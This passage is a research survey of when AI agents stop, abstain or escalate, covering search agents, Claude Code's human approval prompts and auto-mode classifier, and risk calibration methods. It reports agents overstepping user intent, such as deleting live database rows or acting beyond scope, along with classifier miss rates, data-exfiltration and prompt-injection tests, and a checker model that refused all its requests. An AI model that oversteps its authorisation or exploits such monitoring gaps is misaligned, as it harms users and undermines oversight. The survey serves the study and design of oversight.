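In the agentic systems of 2025 and 2026, the language model chooses each query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that developers mostly train such agents with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. An agent that answers "not enough information" therefore gets the same reward as one that guesses wrong. The paper adds abstention as a permitted way for the agent to finish.

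Other developers leave the searching to the model but add a separate rule for stopping. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a judge model assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and, if it isn't, identifies the missing information for the next query. *TASR* (2026) stops when the model gives the same answer twice in a row with enough confidence, which shows that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) measures how much new material each search returns. It redirects the agent when searches return too little new material, and stops the run only after several redirections have failed.

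### What counts as enough evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. If the question is "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. A system can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

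Models abstained less when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, since the text often contains the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models frequently gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

When the text was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, from memory, by inference or by luck, so always abstaining in these cases would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from both the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. They tested it with Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Compared with using confidence alone, it raised accuracy on the answered questions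 by over five percentage points when Gemini answered about 70% of the questions. Adding the sufficiency label did not improve results for the smaller Gemma 27B on a harder set of questions.

### When more searching helps and when it harms

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With up to ten searches per question, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the abstention rate on the unanswerable half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped by more than half. The rate for the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

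On average across the nine models, search increases the number of correct outcomes unless about two thirds or more of the questions are unanswerable. It also roughly doubled the cost of each correct outcome. For o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, but abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse as the search limit rose to 19.

The content of the search results explains part of this. On unanswerable questions, models abstained at least 89% of the time when every relevant document indicated that there was no answer, and at most 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support one. Only 13% to 22% of the documents returned indicated that there was no answer. People write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows, so searching longer tends to add misleading support. In a related test, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026)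 removed all documents that supported the correct answer from the search results, and every model then did worse with search than without it.

Agents also keep searching when they can tell it isn't working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents up to eight actions per question and replaced some or all of their search results with irrelevant paragraphs. When asked separately about each result from a failing source, the agents called it useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Telling the smaller models about the action limit mostly made them keep searching until they reached it. When the limit doubled to 16, they answered on the sixteenth action and made about twice as many calls for no gain.

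A rule outside the model that allowed only a final answer after five useless results raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%. But the scoring gave no credit for an unanswered question, so a wrong guess from memory scored no worse than no answer. Haiku was right on 114 (40%) of the 284 questions the rule forced it to answer. An airline could hardly let its agent act on evidence that weak, and would do better to use the rule to trigger abstention or escalation.

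The search tool can also report when it has found nothing reliable. An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when nothing in the collection answers the question. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested the effect of adding this report, using 557 questions with and without their source passages in an index of 21 million passages. For Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, abstention on questions without a source rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstention rose by only 1.9 percentage points. They answered from memory instead and were right on 39% of those questions.

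That tool was given a list of the missing sources in advance, whereas a real one has to detect them and will sometimes be wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, a strict language-model judge caught 61% and 71% of the missing sources in the two question sets, but it also refused 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. A detector that uses less compute, calibrated to refuse at most 5% of answerable questions, caught 16% and 37%.

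### MuninAI with the source present and absent

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant, Munin, that searches a group's collection of scientific papers. Its harness, the software around the model, lets the model search repeatedly and read papers in full. The reading tool must quote a supporting sentence or report that it found none. The table gives coverage and then selective risk for three models. The first three rows use 199 questions whose source paper is in the collection. The last two use 50 questions asked twice, first with the source papers present and then with them removed. Internet access was switched off so that the agent couldn't find the papers elsewhere.

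| Condition | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, model alone | 73.4% / 54.1% | 96.0% / 59.7% | 84.4% / 51.8% |
| Present, one fixed search | 25.1% / 50.0% | 50.2% / 58.0% | 12.6% / 20.0% |
| Present, harness | 93.5% / 7.0% | 92.5% / 5.4% | 62.8% / 10.4% |
| Present, harness offline | 70.0% / 8.6% | 58.0% / 6.9% | 50.0% / 20.0% |
| Removed, harness offline | 14.0% / 71.4% | 8.0% / 50.0% | 6.0% / 33.3% |

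For the Qwen models, the harness cut selective risk from over 50% to 7% or less at high coverage. A single search that put five documents in front of the model was worse than no search, because the Qwen models often declined when those five didn't contain the answer. (The low coverage of gpt-oss-20b in that row has another cause: 162 of its runs ended without any final message.)

In the last row, Qwen3.6's selective risk is 71.4% because five of its seven answers were wrong, but its accepted-failure rate is only 10% of the 50 questions. For the other two models, that rate is 4% and 2%. Fischer and colleagues didn't run the models alone on the questions with removed sources. On the 199 questions, the models alone gave wrong answers 40% to 57% of the time, which is probably a fair comparison because a missing paper can't affect a model that doesn't use the collection.

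This safety leaves more questions unanswered. With the source present but no internet access, Qwen3.8 did not answer 42% of the questions. In the larger set, restoring internet access turned 41 of its 55 abstentions into correct answers, so searching somewhere new was often worthwhile. But a prompt that encouraged more thorough research raised the median number of tool calls from 10.5 to 20.5 without improving accuracy, and Fischer and colleagues eventually imposed a fixed limit of 30 calls. Giving the loop an explicit way to conclude that a paper is missing helped more. Correct abstention on missing-source questions rose from 20% to 67% in the upgrade that introduced this option.

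### How many searches are worth making

If a source exists and each search independently finds it with probability p, then

probability that k searches find it = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If no source exists, the probability is zero for any k, but each search still gives the check another chance to make a mistake. If the check wrongly passes bad text with probability f, then

probability of at least one false pass in k searches = 1 − (1 − f)^k

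The table uses p = 50% and f = 5%.

| Searches allowed | Existing source found | Bad text passed when no source exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have no source. Raising the limit from five searches to ten finds about 24 more sources for the other 800 questions, but it also lets bad text through for about 35 more of the 200 without a source.

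A failed search is also evidence that no source exists. On the same assumptions, the chance that a source exists starts at 80% and falls to 67% after one failed search and 20% after four. A fifth search then has a 10% chance of success, so it is justified only if finding the source is worth more than ten times the cost of a search.

In practice, repeated searches are rarely independent. A reworded query to the same collection tends to return many of the same passages, so the chance of finding the source rises more slowly than the formula predicts. False passes should also accumulate more slowly, because a check that has rejected a passage once will probably reject it again. Searching a different collection is closer to an independent attempt.

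A 5% error rate is realistic for a good check. The S2G-RAG judge had a false-positive rate of 6.44% on HotpotQA, which would give a 49% chance of at least one false pass in ten independent tries. It also rejected 31.6% of adequate evidence, and each such rejection causes an unnecessary search. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) notes that stopping at the first pass lets one early mistake end the run, even if the next search would have found the right text. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming, where a model rewrites its code until it passes a set of tests. Retrying cannot lower the chance that a bad program passes the tests, and the best number of attempts was often below ten.

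### Counting and logging retries

A run that searches four times and then answers could count as zero interventions (it ended in an answer), one (a run in which the system intervened) or three (the extra searches). The choice changes the reported risk as well as the intervention rate. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the airline's agent does the following:

- It answers 700 after one search, and 20 of those answers are wrong.
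- It answers 200 after four searches, and 25 of those are wrong.
- It abstains or escalates on 100 after four searches.

| What counts as an intervention | Intervention rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention and escalation only | 10% | 90% | 5.0% |
| Any run with an extra search or a stop | 30% | 70% | 2.9% |

Counting every event separately gives 900 extra searches and 100 stops, or one intervention per run on average. The agent behaved identically in both rows, but the second makes the system look safer because it leaves out the 25 wrong answers that customers received after a retry. A pooled intervention rate that includes retries, like ToolChain-CRC's, is useful for measuring how often the system departs from its normal course. But every answer that reaches a customer should count towards risk, however many searches came before it.

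"Extra search" also needs a definition. Munin averages seven to nine tool calls per question, and many questions need several documents. If every search after the first counted as an intervention, nearly all of its runs would contain one. Counting only searches that follow a failed evidence check is more informative.

For each run, the log should record the number of extra searches, the reason for each, the time and tokens they used, and the final outcome: a right or wrong answer, an abstention, an escalation or an exhausted budget. To combine token use and searches in one measure, Xie and colleagues add the tokens the model generates, a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search, then divide the total by the number of correct outcomes, including correct abstentions.

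Another search can't fix every failure, so it matters why the evidence is weak. Munin's reading tool distinguishes a paper that doesn't contain the answer from one it couldn't parse, one outside the part of the collection being searched, and one that is missing. An unreadable file needs repair, while a paper outside the search's scope calls for a wider search. An early version of Munin's logs also left out the passages that two of its retrieval stages returned, which made it look in three evaluation runs as if the harness did nothing to ground answers in the sources.

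### When the document collection drifts

As documents disappear or become harder to find, each search is less likely to succeed (p falls), so the agent searches and abstains more often. With a limit of four searches, a fall in p from 50% to 20% raises the average number of searches from 1.9 to 3.0 and the share of existing sources that the agent misses from 6% to 41%.

Accuracy may barely fall when agents search a worse collection of documents. Xie and colleagues gave six models a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in place of a 2025 one. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.3 points and abstention on unanswerable ones by 2.3 points, but the cost per correct outcome rose by 23%. With a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with the 2025 copy and the cost was 3.6 times as high. A rise in searches per run can therefore be an earlier sign of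 weak evidence than a drop in accuracy.

Outdated documents can have the opposite effect. If the airline shortens its refund deadline but leaves the old page in the collection, the agent finds a clear rule on its first search. The text is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so it passes the check and the customer gets the wrong deadline. The intervention rate stays the same or falls. Catching this error requires dating documents, removing superseded versions, or comparing answers with the current rules.

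The check's threshold can also go out of date. Munin's search tool drops outside results that score below 0.62 for relevance. Fischer and colleagues set that figure from 30 examples with scores between about 0.57 and 0.77, and they warn that it must be reset for a different subject or a different encoder, the model that turns text into searchable numbers. To monitor these problems, an operator can repeat Munin's paired test on a schedule, running the same questions once with their sources in the collection and once without. More abstentions when the sources are present suggest that retrieval has weakened or the check has become too strict, while more answers when they are absent suggest that the check is letting bad evidence through.

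## Human approval in Claude Code and the classifier that took it over

When another search can't settle whether an action is safe, a system can ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and reach the network. By default, it used to ask for approval before each edit or command. This was escalation without selection, because nothing estimated an action's risk before a person saw it. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether doubtful actions may run.

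### What an approval rate leaves open

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively".

They may be, but the rate can't establish it. Write d for the share of prompts that propose something harmful, s for the share of harmful prompts that the user rejects, and f for the share of harmless ones rejected:

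rejection rate = d × s + (1 − d) × f

An approval log shows only the overall rejection rate, which is the left-hand side of the equation. A 3% rejection rate could come from a perfect reviewer when 3% of prompts are harmful (s = 100%, f = 0), or equally from a reviewer who rejects 3% of all prompts at random and so misses 97% of the harmful ones.

Anthropic contrasts this 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude proposes one before it starts editing, which shows that users don't approve every dialogue that appears. But there are more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command, such as preferring a different approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure attention to danger.

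The approval rate also excludes every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If users mostly exempted safe commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should have been for questionable commands, and the approval rate should have fallen. It rose instead, possibly because users paid less attention, though better models that propose fewer bad commands would also raise it.

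### A dangerous command in front of 1,053 testers

To measure s directly, a researcher has to know which prompts deserve rejection, and the simplest way to know is to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the prompt's text changed.

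The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), and the auto-mode classifier blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
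| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

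The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary work, Claude Code's users reject 3% of all prompts, which is close to the testers' later rate. The two groups differ, but the comparison suggests that a tired reviewer barely distinguishes a dangerous command from a routine one.

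The study reports no block rate for harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have achieved a perfect score of 1,053. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% is based on far fewer independent judgements than the sample size implies.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose database is at stake might read more carefully, and would know things about the project that a hired tester couldn't. But the planted commands were meant to be obvious, and people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. He also points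 out that 11% of the commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

### Approval fatigue outside Anthropic's study

Independent evidence supports the general finding but doesn't reproduce the 13.6% figure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

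Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without looking, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after an adjustment for how much they used agents. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages are rough.

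The format of the approval prompt may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). A prompt shows the command but not its effect on the files, and a short command can start a long script that the user never sees.

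*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, which makes it less likely that they had become easier to approve. The data can't rule out that reviewers had correctly learned that the agents were reliable, because the study didn't include planted errors.

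Researchers can also test people's judgement by planting a preference in the agent when there is no wrong answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference a data analysis to do with an AI agent. A coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour at each of several choices. Analysts judging independently should have matched the agent's preference about half the time, but they went with it 86% of the time. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

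### Weak review and the break-even point

By Chow's rule, with a review cost of 5 and a harm of 100, an airline should send a rebooking to a person when its chance of failing is above 5%. That assumed the person always corrects the error. If the person corrects only a share r of failures and leaves good runs alone, then for a run with failure probability p,

cost of accepting = 100p

cost of reviewing = 5 + 100p(1 − r)

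Review is cheaper when 100pr is greater than 5, so the break-even probability is 5/(100r). If r is the testers' 13.6%, the break-even probability is 0.05/0.136, or about 37%.

| Reviewer | Failures corrected | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 5% |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 29% |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 37% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 100% |

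In the last row, review never produces a net gain, because even for a run that is certain to fail, the benefit of 5 only offsets the penalty of 5 for reviewing it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, reviewing everything cost less than the selective check if reviewers were perfect. If reviewers are as inattentive as the testers, reviewing everything costs 22,280, more than the 20,000 for no review. The selective check costs 18,960, which is still slightly less than no review, because 75% of the runs it stops would fail, well above the 37% at which review breaks even.

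Few commands that trigger a permission prompt can be anywhere near 37% likely to cause serious harm, so at these prices asking about every command wastes money. If the harm cost 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%, and even a poor reviewer could be worth asking. This is one reason to keep people involved in changes to live systems. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

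The calculation uses a fixed r, but the testers' r fell as prompts accumulated. An unnecessary prompt therefore makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next dangerous command, in addition to taking time to answer.

### How auto mode decides

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as Anthropic released it in March. An action passes through the following steps.

1. **Rules.** Claude Code allows file reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything, along with actions that match the user's own narrow rules. It sets aside broad rules that would let the agent run any code it liked, because those would bypass the classifier.
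2. **Edits inside the project.** These also go ahead without the classifier, since programmers can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to the classifier, which first answers only "block" or "allow", with an instruction to lean towards blocking.
4. **Reasoning stage.** If the filter flags an action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
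5. **Deny and continue.** If the classifier still objects, the action doesn't run. Claude receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer route, and not to work around the block.
6. **Return to a person.** After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

Most of auto mode's interventions are therefore abstentions from a single action, after which the run continues. Auto mode escalates to a person only as a last step. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product, auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. When no person is present, the March version ended the process after too many blocks, while the current version leaves the blocked action undone and lets Claude continue.

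The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the tool output because it may contain hostile text. But without this context, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up.

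The limits of 3 and 20 blocks also give the user a rough warning when the classifier starts blocking too much harmless work. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, an agent doing harmless work would need about 5,000 actions to collect 20 blocks. If a change of infrastructure raised the rate to 37%, it would need about 54. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. The limits give no warning when the classifier starts letting too much through, because it then produces fewer blocks.

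### Errors at each stage

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps allowed | Synthetic data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

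The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets through about a ninth of the oversteps that the filter had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common oversteps are. If one action in 1,000 is an overstep, then in 10,000 actions the reasoning stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through one more overstep. At that rate, the stage is worth having unless a missed overstep is more than roughly 800 times as bad as a false block.

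The base rate matters here, as it did for AgentAbstain's models. Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, the full system would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 oversteps in those 10,000 actions, so about one block in six would be warranted.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, because each case was one that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

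In March, Anthropic called auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. The August study is consistent with that and suggests that few people review so carefully.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at production level, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

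Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may differ in their projects, their experience and how much they delegate. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the pipeline flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 manual and 7 auto-mode sessions per 10,000, reversing the ranking. Auto mode has the lower rate of serious harm per session only if the pipeline flags its sessions less than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates.

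Anthropic also reports that auto-mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Some of the difference may come from uninterrupted work, and some from the kind of developer who adopts auto mode early.

### Tests by outsiders

Two outside firms tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode through content the agent read, and none succeeded. With permission checks off, such attempts still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

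Auto mode did much worse in academic tests of vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) used 128 tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted targets are not, such as a request to clean up old files that doesn't specify whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended scope. One cause was step 2 of the design. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier, because the agent got the same result by editing files inside the project. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of those out of scope and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

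Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, not to an error by Anthropic. If a team's requests become vaguer, its miss rate can therefore climb from 17% towards 81% even though the classifier hasn't changed.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each product's checker judged its own agent's actions.

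| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two checkers blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. On these tasks, none of the three did detectably better than stopping runs at random.

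Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent Claude Code's recorded checks to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Missing information turned out to matter more than the model. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, the rule that made them wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, for instance that the agent may delete only files belonging to a particular user. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% is a repeat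 of the test in the table. The checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, so the individual figures are unstable.)

Tool output also became useful once the scope was stated. In tests that used the same procedure for ten model settings, it cut misses from 9% to 2%, which suggests that Anthropic's decision to withhold it reduces accuracy somewhat. The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence. None proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

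Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, and real users will write less complete ones. Still, the result shows that a person at a prompt can contribute something a classifier can't, because the person who made the request usually knows whose files they meant. The paid testers had no such knowledge and didn't need it to judge the planted commands, so the 13.6% is weak evidence of how well people would judge this kind of case.

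### Turns, sessions and tool calls

The measured rate of human intervention depends heavily on the unit counted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before auto mode existed, used several units. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. A session can contain many turns, and a turn can contain many tool calls.

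| Unit | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Full automatic approval, new against experienced users | About 20%, rising to over 40% |
| Turn | Interruptions by the user, new against experienced users | 5%, rising to about 9% |
| Session | Human interventions among Anthropic's staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4, falling to 3.3 |
| Tool call | Some human involvement, simplest against most complex tasks | 87% against 67% |

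The second row shows people intervening more as they gain experience, while the third shows them intervening less over time. The rows cover different people, so they don't conflict, but even one user could show both trends. A newcomer who interrupts 5% of 40 short turns per session averages two interruptions. If the same person later interrupts 9% of 15 longer turns, the average falls to 1.35 interruptions per session.

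Anthropic interprets the first two rows as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers likewise stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

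The figures per tool call come from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way and 80% had at least one safeguard, while 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when it didn't, so the true level of involvement is probably lower. Long coding jobs also count for more than short ones because they contain more calls. By Chow's rule, the most important figure is human involvement in the irreversible 0.8%, but the average over all calls would be compatible with people having reviewed all of those actions or none of them.

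Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. When Claude stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, gathering diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarifying a vague request in 13%, and seeking approval before acting in 11%. Only the last two closely resemble the abstentions that AgentAbstain tests. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so these records don't show how many of an agent's stops in ordinary work are not needed.

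Of 100 harmless commands that would have required approval, the old default sent all 100 to a person, who rejected about 3. In auto mode, the March classifier blocks an average of 0.4 of them, and a person usually sees none. The rate looks higher when counted per session. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reports at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. The two figures are compatible, because a 0.4% rate of false blocks would alone produce that result in sessions of about 26 reviewed actions.

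The current version of auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A fall in the overall intervention rate after August would therefore reflect both fewer permission prompts and fewer questions from the agent, which affect risk differently. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Yang and colleagues found the classifier weakest on such instructions, and a question to the user could have supplied the missing scope.

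## Controlling risk across a whole agent run with ToolChain-CRC

Auto mode's miss rate ranged from 17% to 81% depending on the requests, and its published design doesn't hold the classifier to a fixed limit on missed failures. With ToolChain-CRC, the operator sets the highest accepted-failure rate they will tolerate, and the method uses a calibration set of past runs to calculate how doubtful a run may look before the system must intervene. The method's guarantee comes from conformal risk control, a general statistical technique that Opoku and Banahene apply to whole runs instead of final answers.

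### Conformal risk control

Suppose the airline has 99 past runs with known outcomes. A check has given each run a score for how doubtful it looks, and the system will accept any new run that scores at or below a threshold. The airline wants at most 8% of all runs to be both accepted and wrong. It can try each candidate threshold on the past runs and count the failures that the threshold would have let through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the airline keeps its promise if it takes the highest threshold for which

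(accepted failures in the calibration set + 1) / (calibration runs + 1) ≤ target

With 99 runs and a target of 8%, the rule allows at most 7 accepted failures, because (7 + 1)/100 is exactly 8%. The rule adds 1 to count the next run, whose outcome is still unknown, as an accepted failure.

The proof uses a hypothetical observer who knows the outcomes of all 100 runs, the 99 old ones and the new one. The observer picks the highest threshold at which no more than 8 of the 100 are accepted failures. If the new run is equally likely to be any of the 100, its chance of being an accepted failure is at most 8%. The airline can't see the new outcome, so it assumes the new run will be an accepted failure and allows only 7 among the other 99. Its threshold is therefore never higher than the observer's. Lowering a threshold can't create an accepted failure, so the 8% limit still holds.

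This argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, so the newest run is statistically no different from the others. Drift breaks this assumption. The argument also assumes that the loss is monotone, meaning that accepting more runs never lowers the number of accepted failures.

The 8% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. An airline has only one calibration set, so its own accepted-failure rate may be higher. If the runs are independent and no scores are tied, about 46% of calibration sets of this size give a threshold whose true accepted-failure rate is above 8%, and about 8% give one above 12%. The rate varies less with larger sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images to set a 10% limit on the share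 of polyp tissue that a program missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

An average over all runs can also hide a high failure rate in a small group of them. If refunds make up 5% of the airline's runs, the system could accept every refund run, get them all wrong, and still meet the 8% target. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, show the same problem across the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email. On InjecAgent, a test of attacks hidden in text that agents read, they calibrated all fields together with a 10% limit. The overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked field that determined where an action was directed.

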